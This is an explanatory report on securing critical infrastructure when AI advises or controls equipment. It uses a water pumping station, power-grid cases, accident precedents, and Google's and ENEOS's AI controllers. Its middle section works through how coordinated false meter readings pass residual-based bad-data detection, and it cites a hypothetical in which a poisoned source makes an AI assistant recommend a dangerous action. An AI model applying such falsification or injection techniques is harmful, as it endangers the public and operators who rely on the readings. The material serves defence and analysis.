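# Digital and Physical Security When AI Runs Critical Infrastructure

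## How infrastructure is controlled and who has guarded it

Critical infrastructure means systems such as energy, water and transport whose failure would endanger the public or the economy. Computers run much of its equipment, and artificial intelligence (AI) now advises, tunes or directs some of those computers. Cybersecurity protects the computers and networks from attack, while physical security protects sites, equipment and staff from intrusion, sabotage and theft. Companies have commonly given these jobs to separate departments, and engineers elsewhere in the company worked to keep machinery from harming people when parts fail.

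Information technology (IT) handles business data such as bills, email and payroll. Operational technology (OT) monitors or moves physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks as examples. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

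### A pumping station

Suppose that a station pumps drinking water into a five-metre-deep tank on a hill, from which the water runs down to a town. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves, breakers or motors. The PLC starts the pump when the level falls to 3 metres and stops it at 4.5 metres, two set points chosen by staff. The pump changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the PLC compares it with the set points again. Engineers call this a closed control loop, because the output feeds back into the input. In an open loop, the pump would follow fixed settings, such as running from midnight to four o'clock, whatever the level. In manual mode, a person would switch it on and off.

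This works without anyone at the station. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software lets staff monitor and control many controllers from one place. A server in the control room collects readings from each station over radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. It does this at fixed intervals, and NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. The control-room staff see the level on a screen and can send the PLC a new set point. If the link fails, the PLC can keep running the pump with its existing settings.

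SEL, a manufacturer of control equipment, describes a similar arrangement for lift stations, which raise wastewater out of a well. SCADA normally controls the pumps, but if it fails, a local automatic controller or a person on site takes over. This local and hand control is the station's manual fallback, which keeps it running without the central computers. Four float switches mark the low-low, low, high and high-high levels.

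The tank in the example also has a float switch at 4.8 metres that cuts power to the pump whatever the PLC commands. The switch is a simple safety system, meaning separate equipment that forces a process into a safe state when the process crosses a limit. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants use more elaborate safety systems with their own sensors, logic and valves. NIST explains that designers traditionally kept these systems physically and logically separate from the main controls so that they would keep working if the controls failed. Some newer products combine control and safety functions, sometimes in a single device from one supplier. This lets the two exchange information but makes them less separate.

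A separate shutoff switch gives no protection if staff have put it in the wrong place. On 14 December 2005, the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk pumped-storage power plant in Missouri, which held 5.67 billion litres when full, overflowed and collapsed. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials lists design and construction flaws, a programming error in the instruments and human errors among the causes. No attacker or AI was involved. The reservoir had separate level probes to stop the pumps. RIZZO's engineering report on the failure concluded that the probes should have acted whenever the water came within two feet of the top of the wall. With working probes, a failure of the ordinary instruments might have caused operating problems but would not have had much effect on the dam's safety. Employees of the power company Ameren told investigators that they had raised the probes so high that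 the water never touched them, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007).

### The levels of a control network

Engineers often use the Purdue model to sort an industrial site's computers into levels, from 0, where the machinery is, to 5, the company's business network. The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and partners in six countries. The third column applies the model to the pumping station.

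| Level | What belongs there | At the pumping station | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Level sensor, pump motor, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, control screens | The SCADA screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
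| 3: site-wide supervisory | Databases of past readings, production management | Records of the operator's pumps and tanks | Predicting maintenance, recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office systems | Billing, email, purchasing | Language models and agents for business work, threat detection |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the OT network.

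The levels also serve as security boundaries. NIST advises operators to set their firewalls so that only neighbouring levels can connect, which stops an office laptop at level 4 from sending commands directly to a PLC at level 1. A stricter option is a unidirectional gateway, which passes data in only one direction. An AI model that only reads pump data can receive it through such a gateway, but a model that adjusts the pumps from outside needs a path back to the lower levels, and an intruder may be able to use the same path.

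### Three professions with different priorities

Cybersecurity staff protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. Functional safety engineers keep equipment from harming people when parts fail. From here on, "safety" on its own means functional safety. Physical security staff manage fences, locks, cameras and guards.

Safety engineers plan mainly for wear, storms and honest mistakes, and often respond by adding a spare. A second, identical PLC helps if a circuit burns out but does little against an intruder who can send both the same command. NIST warns that the redundancy in SCADA systems may not be enough to withstand a malicious attack. *Cyber-Physical Security and Critical Infrastructure* (2023), published by two private security industry associations, the International Security Ligue and the Confederation of European Security Services,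 gives an example from the power grid. Manufacturers design networked transformers to withstand lightning, hurricanes and power fluctuations, but a deliberate physical attack can easily damage them.

According to the two associations, the departments became separate because companies set up a new team each time they acquired something new to protect, such as data or reputation, and each team planned with little regard for the others. Some departments, they say, later resisted coordination for fear of losing power. This account is plausible, although the associations' paper supports it more with illustrations than with data, and their members sell security services and have an interest in a wider idea of security.

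Differences in priority are better documented. According to NIST, information security programmes typically rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. In OT the order is safety, availability, integrity, confidentiality. At the pumping station, for example, a thief who copies last month's water levels does little damage, but a stopped pump can leave the town without water. OT equipment also commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and staff often cannot restart it without disturbing the process, whereas office staff can reboot a faulty computer and replace it after three to five years.

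A software patch brings these priorities into conflict. If a supplier publishes a fix for a flaw in the station's PLC, an IT department would usually install it promptly, often automatically. In OT, NIST explains, both the supplier and the operator need to test the fix thoroughly, and the operator has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Some systems need revalidation afterwards, and some run on operating systems so old that no patches exist. An attacker can use the flaw during the delay, but a bad update installed in a hurry may stop the pump or silence an alarm. NIST's rule that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable" does not fully settle when to patch, since an open flaw can impair safety too. Where equipment cannot support a protective measure, NIST suggests a substitute, such as a firewall that inspects and blocks hostile traffic before it reaches the controller.

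Doors cause a similar dispute. A fail-safe electric lock opens when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. Fire engineers want people to be able to leave a burning control room, while guards worry that an intruder could open a fail-safe door by cutting the power or setting off the fire alarm. A common compromise is a handle that always opens the door from the inside while the outside stays locked. Door locks also concern cybersecurity staff, because in the access systems that NIST describes, a server checks each badge before the door unlocks. An attacker who controls that server may be able to let people in, or to keep field staff away from the pumps during an emergency.

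Confusion between the professions has contributed to a major accident. Three days before Taum Sauk failed, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot north of London and exploded, injuring more than 40 people. *Buncefield* (2011) is the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major accident hazards. Much like the pumping station, the tank had a gauge that fed a control-room screen and an independent high-level switch. At 3:05 in the morning the gauge stuck, so the alarms that depended on its reading could not sound. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The switch also failed, because its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position and the installer's staff had left the padlock off. The manufacturer had not made the padlock's purpose clear, and the staff seem to have mistaken this part of the safety system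 for an optional security measure against tampering.

### Two meanings of convergence

People in the field use "convergence" for two developments that do not always go together. Technical convergence is the linking of systems that were once separate. Early OT was isolated and ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. Ethernet, internet protocols and wireless devices have been replacing these, which NIST says brings new vulnerabilities as well as new capabilities. Once systems are linked, weak protection of one kind can undo strong protection of another. NIST gives the example of a remote site secured by little more than a padlock, where an intruder who gets in can reach part of the OT network. Physical controls can also help protect digital systems. For example, NIST recommends that staff leave the physical key on a PLC in the "Run" position except during programming.

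Organisational convergence means joining departments' responsibilities through shared risk assessments, shared incident plans, and one manager over several departments or at least regular meetings between them. In 2021, CISA published a guide to joining security departments. *Cyber-Physical Security and Critical Infrastructure* criticises companies for not greatly changing how they manage security, even though digital and physical threats have mixed. The paper's own remedy mostly joins physical and IT security, and gives safety engineers a small part. NIST asks for a team of control engineers, control-room staff and IT security professionals to consider how security measures affect the industrial process.

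An operator can have either kind of convergence without the other. Linked networks under departments that never talk to each other are probably the worst combination, because nobody sees the whole route from an office computer to a pump. But not everything should be connected. The high-level switch on the tank is useful because it has no connection to the SCADA network. The people responsible for the switch should talk to the cybersecurity staff, which they can do without connecting it.

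### Three roles of AI

Discussions of AI and infrastructure often run together three situations that call for different evidence and different defences.

A learned controller is a machine-learning model whose output sets or adjusts the commands sent to equipment. At the pumping station, it might choose the set points every hour to save electricity. Some models only advise the control-room staff, who can ignore the advice. CISA urges caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Problems can arise without an attacker, because a model can become less accurate as the process moves away from its training data, for instance after a new housing estate changes the town's demand for water.

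Attackers may target the AI itself by feeding it false sensor readings, corrupting its training data or altering the model. If the system is built on a language model, they may also hide instructions in text that the model will process, which is called prompt injection. CISA notes that such manipulation can produce wrong results or bypass safety measures, and that ordinary weaknesses such as poor access control remain. A model that only gives advice can also be a target if staff usually follow it.

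**AI is an attacker's tool.** An attacker may use a model to find flaws, write malicious code or carry out steps of a break-in. The victim need not use any AI. For example, a twenty-year-old PLC with no password is vulnerable, and removing a learned controller from the station would not protect it.

The roles can combine, as when an attacker uses one model to deceive another that runs pumps. But we can infer little about one role from evidence about another. For example, a test in which a model breaks into an industrial network does not measure how reliably a learned controller runs a pump, and a learned controller that has worked well for years may still be vulnerable to tampering.

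### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the operator of the pumping station has bought a learned controller. One night it raises the pump's stop level to 5.1 metres, which is above the rim of the tank. The PLC accepts the number because nobody programmed an upper limit. A contractor left the high-level switch disabled after its last test. The tank overflows, and the water undermines a road and injures a driver.

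Several parties contributed. The AI developer trained the model, an integrator connected it to the PLC without a limit, the contractor neglected the switch, and the control-room staff may have stopped checking set points that had been right for a year. The operator chose all of them. CISA says that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and wants operators to agree roles in advance with the AI developer, the OT supplier and any integrator. This guidance is voluntary and does not specify which humans should be held accountable after an accident.

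Buncefield is a precedent, though it did not involve AI. The company that legally operated the site, Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd, had no employees, and the oil company Total ran the depot from day to day. The COMAH Competent Authority still held that Hertfordshire Oil Storage could choose how to carry out its duties but could not delegate its obligations as operator. The courts convicted five companies, including the maker and the installer of the switch, which shows that a supplier can be guilty alongside the operator. They fined Total £2.6 million, Hertfordshire Oil Storage £1.45 million, and the maker and the installer £1,000 each. These fines are a poor guide to each company's share of the blame, because English courts also consider what a company can pay.

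The Buncefield investigators could work out how the lever moved and what the missing padlock should have done. A set point of 5.1 metres would be harder to explain. CISA lists the difficulty of understanding a model's decisions among the main risks of AI in OT, because it complicates correcting errors and auditing the system. The number might come from model drift, a faulty level sensor, a network intruder or someone who climbed the fence and bent the float. Different professions handle these problems, probably under different contracts, and the operator would have to decide whom to call before it knew the cause.

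## How a false signal or a bad decision becomes physical harm, in theory

The tank at the pumping station can overflow because a controller makes a bad decision, such as setting a stop level of 5.1 metres, or because it receives a false signal. If the level sensor sticks at 4.4 metres, a working PLC will keep the pump running because it has no other reading to check against. Power grids have more meters than they need, and control-room software compares the readings to find faulty ones. In 2009 three computer scientists proved that an attacker who falsifies the right readings in coordination can pass this check, however large the falsification.

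### False readings that agree with each other

Control-room staff cannot see the condition of a whole grid directly. A program called a state estimator works it out from the meter readings, and the staff use the result to judge, for example, whether the grid could withstand the loss of a power station. In its simplest form, the estimator assumes that

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's condition, and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H relates x to z and depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. Because there are more readings than unknowns, the estimator finds the x that best fits the readings, usually by least squares. This estimate is written x̂. The estimator then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. An alarm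 sounds if the length of the residual exceeds a threshold, which engineers set according to how many false alarms they can tolerate.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, considered an attacker who adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. Suppose the attacker picks any list c and sets a = Hc. The false readings are then exactly those that the grid would produce if its condition were x + c. The best-fitting estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

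(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the residual from before the attack, so an alarm that was silent then stays silent. The calculation does not limit the size of c.

In a small example grid, three identical lines join substations A, B and C in a triangle, and each line has one meter. With suitable units, the flow from A to C is x₁, the flow from B to C is x₂, and the flow from A to B is x₁ − x₂. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The meters read 10, 4 and 6 megawatts, which is consistent because 10 − 4 = 6.

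| Attacker adds | Readings | Estimate x̂ | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 4, 6 | 10, 4 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 12, 4, 6 | 11.33, 4.67 | 1.15 |
| (2, 0, 2) | 12, 4, 8 | 12, 4 | 0 |

If the attacker changes only the first meter, the estimator cannot fit all three readings and leaves a gap of two thirds of a megawatt at each, for a combined residual of 1.15 megawatts. If the meters typically err by 0.3 megawatts, a threshold that gives one false alarm in a hundred checks would be about 0.77 megawatts, so this residual sets off the alarm. The falsification (2, 0, 2), which equals H times (2, 0), passes because the first reading minus the second still equals the third (12 − 4 = 8).

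The same trick can hide a real overload. If line A–C can safely carry 11 megawatts and the true flows are 12, 4 and 8, an attacker who subtracts (2, 0, 2) from the readings makes the screen show 10, 4 and 6 while the line overheats.

### What the attacker needs

The proof assumes that the attacker knows H and can alter the chosen readings, both of which are hard. H changes whenever staff take equipment out of service, and power companies normally keep it in well-guarded control centres. Many of the meters stand in fenced substations, so guards and locks help protect the calculation. But the attacker does not need many meters. In a simulated grid with 300 buses (points where lines, generators and customers connect) and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually put a chosen error into one unknown by altering 10 meters. In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) also proved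 that an attacker who controls more meters than there are spare readings can always find an undetectable falsification. The triangle has three readings and two unknowns, which leaves one spare, so any two meters are enough.

The proof also relies on a simplified, linear description of the grid, known as the DC model. Real alternating-current grids are nonlinear, so it was unclear whether the attack would work on the software that control rooms use. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) tested it on such software, connected to a virtual grid of 14 substations, in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*. They targeted the reading for a line with a nominal flow of 260 megawatts. When they falsified only that reading, the software detected and removed it once the error exceeded 30 megawatts. When they falsified seven readings from five substations together, an error of 150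 megawatts set off no bad-data alarm. At 200 megawatts the estimator failed to reach an answer, which staff would probably notice.

The attack was partly visible, because at 150 megawatts the software's warnings about what might happen if equipment failed rose from 2 to 27. Staff might have distrusted the screen or taken drastic action to fix a problem that did not exist. The experiment gives little evidence of how hard the break-in would be, because the researchers changed the numbers directly in the software's database. But they point out that one device usually collects all the readings in a substation, so an intruder would need to compromise five devices to change the seven readings.

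Keeping H secret may offer less protection than it once seemed to. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that the blind spot also exists in the nonlinear model. Any readings close enough to a physically possible condition will pass a residual test, however the attacker produced them. They trained a neural network on past readings from simulated grids of up to 200 buses, and it learned to generate such false readings without the grid's exact parameters. A thief could do the same with past readings that operators send to outside companies for analysis.

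### Defences

An operator can make some meters much harder to falsify, for instance with encryption and tamper-proof hardware. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) proved that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks under the DC model. In the triangle, any two meters form such a set. If A–C and B–C are secure, a false reading on A–B will be inconsistent with them. If only A–C is secure, the attacker can still change 10, 4, 6 to 10, 5, 5. Adding meters without protecting them helps less. A fourth meter on the power that A sends out would read 16, and the attacker would have to change that to 20 as well.

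Protected meters and independent checks with phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, are expensive, according to *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025). Researchers have therefore trained machine-learning detectors to recognise false data that the residual test misses. However, an attacker can add a further small disturbance that hides the attack from these detectors as well.

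In moving target defence, the operator slightly alters the reactance of some lines, a property that affects how power divides between them, so that the attacker's copy of H goes out of date. Suppose the operator cuts the reactance of line A–B by a fifth. The third row of H becomes (1.25, −1.25), and the old falsification (2, 0, 2) now leaves a residual of about 0.25, still below the threshold of 0.77. A falsification five times as large would leave about 1.2 and set off the alarm, so a modest change in reactance catches large falsifications but may miss small ones. The choice of line also matters. Adding (2, 2, 0) to the readings passes the check both before and after this change, because it does not alter the difference between A and B.

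In simulations, Chen and colleagues detected up to 94.2% of disguised attacks with a changing pool of neural networks, and more than 99% when they also varied the reactances. Varying the reactances raises operating costs because power no longer flows along the cheapest routes. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, add that most existing methods choose the same change whenever the grid is in the same condition, which an attacker could learn to predict. They trained a generative model to offer the operator several good alternatives. It worked well in simulated grids of 118 and 300 buses but has not yet been tested against real attackers.

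### When a learned controller acts on the estimate

Liu and colleagues had in mind a grid where a person usually decides how to act on the estimate, and they noted that experienced staff might spot something odd that the residual test had missed. A learned controller that acts on the estimate by itself removes that chance. Suppose it cuts generation at A whenever line A–C appears to carry more than 11 megawatts. The false reading of 12 megawatts then makes it cut power that customers need. The attacker does not have to tamper with the model, and a more accurate model would not help, because the command is correct for the readings the model received.

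Some learned controllers turn readings directly into commands, without an estimator. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) examines controllers of this kind for local grids, where readings are noisy and incomplete. If a grid has too few meters to provide redundant readings, a residual test can't detect a false reading because it has nothing to check it against. Training can prepare a controller for random noise, but it may not prepare it for an attacker who chooses false readings that are consistent with one another.

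*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes learned voltage controllers as highly vulnerable to cyberattacks and measurement errors. Laboratory attacks on learned components support this concern. The proposed remedy is to train the controller on deliberately falsified readings, typically with a fixed limit on the size of the falsification. This should help with small disturbances, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a falsification of the form Hc, which can be as large as the attacker wants.

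Ordinary automation has a similar weakness, as the stuck level sensor shows. But engineers can work out what the pumping station's PLC will do at every possible level, because it has only two set points. With a learned controller that takes in hundreds of readings, they can test only a small share of the combinations an attacker might choose.

### The race between harm and intervention

Operators often rely on human supervision to catch such errors, which works only if staff can respond in time. Suppose the tank covers 400 square metres, so the half metre between the normal stop level and the rim holds 200 cubic metres. If the pump fails to stop and water enters 400 cubic metres per hour faster than the town uses it, the tank overflows after 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes. Control-room staff need 20 minutes to notice the problem, and field staff need another 25 to reach the site. By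 then, the tank has been overflowing for 15 minutes and has spilled 100 cubic metres.

The operator could stop the pump remotely, and a 20-minute delay would then leave enough time, but the command would rely on the same network and PLC that may have caused the problem. The operator could also lower the stop level to 4.25 metres. This would give field staff their 45 minutes, but the tank would store 100 cubic metres less water, which the town might need in a fire or a pump breakdown. A flow meter on each pipe would allow faster detection, because software could detect that the tank was gaining 400 cubic metres per hour while its reported level stayed at 4.4 metres. Without this check, the 20-minute estimate is optimistic when the level reading is false, and the first warning might be a phone call about water on the road.

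*SoK*, a review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends measuring the full time from when unsafe behaviour starts to when it is effectively contained. This includes the time spent checking that the alert is real, deciding who may act and confirming that the action worked. The review notes that a fast detector can still do badly on this measure if staff cannot tell from its alerts what to do.

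The blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows how people can fail to respond in time even without an attacker. According to the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the alarm software of the Ohio power company FirstEnergy stopped working shortly after 14:14, and the control-room staff did not realise. Three important lines sagged into trees and switched off between 15:05 and 15:41. After another line switched off at 16:05, the failure spread across much of the north-east in about seven minutes, which left almost no time to act. People could have acted in the hour before that, but they did not know they needed to.

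The CSIRO review warns that AI can act faster than people can supervise it. This is true of some equipment, but even if a controller chooses a bad stop level in a thousandth of a second, the road still takes half an hour to flood, a time set by the size of the tank and the power of the pump. Operators therefore need to calculate this time for each process, and human intervention is an adequate safeguard only where there is enough time for it.

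### Why safety systems must be independent

The tank at the pumping station needs its float switch at 4.8 metres, which would act after 18 minutes, with 12 minutes to spare. An upper limit in the PLC would be cheaper and would block a stop level of 5.1 metres, but it would not help with a stuck sensor, because the reported level would still be in the acceptable range. The float switch works in both cases because it responds to the actual water level.

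The switch protects the tank much better if its failures are independent of failures in the normal controls. Suppose the normal controls fail dangerously once in ten years and the switch fails to work one time in a hundred. If the failures are unrelated, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years. Now suppose the switch is just as reliable on its own, but one control failure in ten also disables it, perhaps because they share a sensor or a power supply. The tank then overflows about once in 92 years, roughly eleven times as often.

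Even these figures may be too optimistic for an attack, because an intruder can disable both devices on purpose. Attackers used the Triton malware to target a plant's safety system. An intruder would at least have to visit the site to disable a switch with no network connection.

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same idea to AI that adjusts security settings at a factory. In the design, which Ghanem tested in simulation, a learned model proposes an action, such as stricter logins, and a separate check compares it with the site's rules. If the action breaks a rule, the system carries out a harmless fallback instead. Ghanem is right that penalising unsafe actions during training cannot replace this check, because a penalty only discourages them. However, the check uses the same estimate of the factory's condition as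 the model does, so false data could mislead both. This makes the check less independent than a float switch.

Safety systems can also cause harm by acting when they should not. A switch that trips too easily leaves the town without water. A power grid may have no obviously safe state, because disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but pushes its power onto others.

### How failures spread between networks

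A power grid needs communications equipment to control it, and that equipment needs electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models this mutual dependence as two networks with equal numbers of nodes, where each node depends on one partner in the other network. When some nodes fail at random, their partners fail too. Any nodes now cut off from the largest connected part of their own network also fail, which disables their partners. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

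Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. For one network with random links, P = p(1 − e^(−kP)). The term in brackets is the chance that a node is still connected to the largest connected part of the network. When two networks depend on each other, a node must be connected in both, so P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

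The square makes the paired networks much more fragile than a single one. With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually and falls apart only when the initial failure removes 75% of its nodes. The paired networks collapse when the initial failure removes about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it almost none do. An operator would therefore see little sign that collapse was near.

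Real grids behave somewhat differently. Power follows the laws of electricity, so losing one line can overload a distant line that is still connected. Some nodes also keep working after their partners stop. The PLC at the pumping station keeps running the pump when its link to the control room fails, and many communications sites have batteries. *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information about Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (Hines and colleagues, 2010) compared models based only on connections with a model of power flow and found that the simpler models could be misleading.

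In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali and colleagues (2017) modelled a grid whose communications network also helps control it during an emergency. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling made the system less vulnerable, the opposite of what the simpler model predicts. This result depends on limiting how failures pass between the networks. Buldyrev and colleagues established that mutual dependence can produce sudden collapse, but their thresholds are unsuitable for estimating the risk to an actual grid.

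### Analysing accidents and attacks together

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) to find dangerous combinations before they happen. Young and Leveson (2014) describe it in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*. The analysis starts with the losses that the organisation cannot accept, such as an injury or a town without water, whereas many security analyses start with possible attackers and the weaknesses they might exploit. The analysts then identify the conditions that could cause these losses, draw the loops through which people and machines control the process, and ask how each command could become unsafe. The table applies the method to the command that stops the pump.

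| How the command goes wrong | Result at the tank | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never comes | The tank overflows | Sensor sticks | Intruder falsifies the level |
| It comes when the pump should run | The tank runs dry | Learned controller misjudges demand | Intruder sends the command |
| It comes too late | The tank overflows briefly | Radio link fails for a while | Intruder jams the link |
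| It lasts too long | The tank runs dry | Staff forget to restore automatic control | Intruder locks staff out |

Each row has the same result whether the cause is an accident or an attack, and often the same remedy. For example, the float switch covers both overflow rows, and manual fallback helps with the two in which the tank runs dry. Safety engineers and cybersecurity staff can therefore work from the same list. The list also suits learned controllers, because analysts can ask what happens if a command is wrong without first explaining how the model might produce it.

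STPA-Sec does not estimate how likely each row is, so an operator with a limited budget still has to decide which to deal with first. Its results also depend on what the analysts can imagine. Schmittner and colleagues (2016), in *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec for Safety and Security Co-analysis*, used it on the battery system of a hybrid vehicle and found several shortcomings in its treatment of security, which they tried to correct. The evidence for the method comes mainly from case studies like this one, which show that it can find hazards but not that plants using it have fewer accidents.

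### The CSIRO framework

Thapa and colleagues propose a broader scheme for critical infrastructure that uses frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models and the agents built on them. Its five parts are new capabilities for attackers and defenders, ways to compromise a system through its data or suppliers, spread between systems, control over decisions, and the organisation's capacity to respond.

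Their main example is hypothetical. A grid operator uses an AI assistant that consults manuals and incident records, and an attacker corrupts one of these sources. The assistant recommends a plausible but dangerous switching action. A tired employee accepts it, other tools reuse the wrong information, and nobody is sure whether the operator or the supplier should respond. A conventional analysis might classify this as prompt injection or data poisoning. The framework traces the event through to its consequences, which draws attention to the hurried decision and the unclear responsibilities, both of which the operator can address.

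The scheme fits the pumping station less well. Its part on control over decisions covers the stop level of 5.1 metres, and its part on capacity to respond covers the slow arrival of field staff. But its account of compromise concentrates on what happens before the AI goes into service, such as corrupted training data or a tampered model. It has no obvious place for an attacker who falsifies live meter readings or an intruder who cuts a padlock. The scheme also distinguishes frontier AI from narrow models, which include most of the learned controllers that tune pumps or voltages. Operators could use the five parts as a checklist for AI assistants, but would need something like STPA-Sec for the equipment.

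The evidence behind the five parts is uneven. Of the 226 sources in the review, 157 concern new capabilities, 65 compromise, 40 control over decisions and 35 capacity to respond. Only 23, about a tenth, concern spread between systems. (Some sources count more than once.) Three of the four mechanisms of spread that the review describes rely partly on a single 2025 paper by Dubber and Lazar on military AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is sparse, and warn that their counts measure what researchers have published rather than how often something happens. Their search terms also required a mention of frontier AI or a similar phrase, which would exclude much of the older research on cascades. The low figure therefore reflects how little anyone knows about AI's part in spreading failures, although researchers know much more about cascades in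 general.

The simplest and most convincing of these mechanisms is a fault in a model that several companies share. If ten water companies buy the same model and the supplier sends out a faulty update, ten tanks may overflow on the same night without any failure spreading between companies. Field staff might have time to reach one tank but not all ten. A float switch at each tank would still work, because it does not depend on the update.

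## Where AI already runs equipment in energy, transport and manufacturing

A faulty update can make ten tanks overflow only if the model has authority over ten pumps. AI systems differ widely in how much they can do without a person's approval. The table below divides this authority into four levels, using the pumping station as the example.

| Step | What the AI does at the pumping station | What can stop a bad output |
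|---|---|---|
| 1. It informs staff | Warns that the tank is filling unusually fast | Staff, who decide what to do |
| 2. It recommends an action | Suggests a stop level of 4.25 metres | Staff, who must enter the number |
| 3. It adjusts settings within fixed limits | Sets the stop level anywhere from 4 to 4.5 metres | The limits, then the float switch |
| 4. It commands equipment directly | Starts and stops the pump | Any limits in the PLC, then the float switch |

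Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control equipment, similarly sorts factory AI into systems that suggest settings to staff, systems that enter the settings themselves, and systems that decide how far each valve should open.

A higher step is not always more dangerous. If staff accept every recommendation without checking, they have in effect moved the AI from step 2 to step 3, but without step 3's fixed limits. A model that commands one valve on a well-protected vessel may also be able to do less harm than one that adjusts settings across a whole grid.

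### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google began using a model that recommended ways to cool its data centres with less electricity. Staff learned from the recommendations but found that carrying them out took too much effort, so they asked whether the AI could do that too. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system Google built in response.

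Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to an AI model in the cloud. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the one that would use the least energy within limits set by the staff. It discarded any action whose effects it could not predict confidently. The data centre's own control system then checked the instruction against a second set of limits before carrying it out. This local check puts the system closer to step 3 than to step 4, although Google called it direct control.

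Staff could switch the AI off at any time, and the ordinary automatic rules would take over. If the AI broke a limit, the system automatically moved to a neutral state. Google kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

Google's AI system for cooling its data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch and about 30% less nine months later. These are Google's own figures, and they compare the data centres with their performance before the AI took over, so other changes during that time could account for part of the improvement. The system also needed constant two-way communication between the cloud and the cooling equipment, which rules out a one-way gateway.

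### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since. In one distillation column, staff adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation could not do this well, partly because rain or snow could change the temperature suddenly.

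Yokogawa and JSR gave the job to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. The model practised on a simulator rather than on the plant. Engineers compared its choices with past operating data, including data from times when something had gone wrong. For the next six months the controller worked at step 2, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Staff reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.

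On 17 January 2022 the companies moved the AI to step 4. It set the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard batch. At the old pace, staff would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Rules limited what it could command, and the plant kept its existing alarms, emergency shutdown equipment and interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Staff could also stop the AI and return to the normal controls.

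The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. The controller had coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. It had also used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did, though this figure excludes the plant's other steam use. By 2026, Sakura said, the controller had run for more than four years without a model-related problem.

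All of this information comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Even if every detail is correct, four years of operation on one column is too little to rule out rare failures. A controller that made a dangerous error once every ten years on average would have about a two-in-three chance of running for four years without one. None of the accounts includes the number of times the limits or interlocks blocked a command, which would reveal more about the model than the absence of accidents.

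### What has followed

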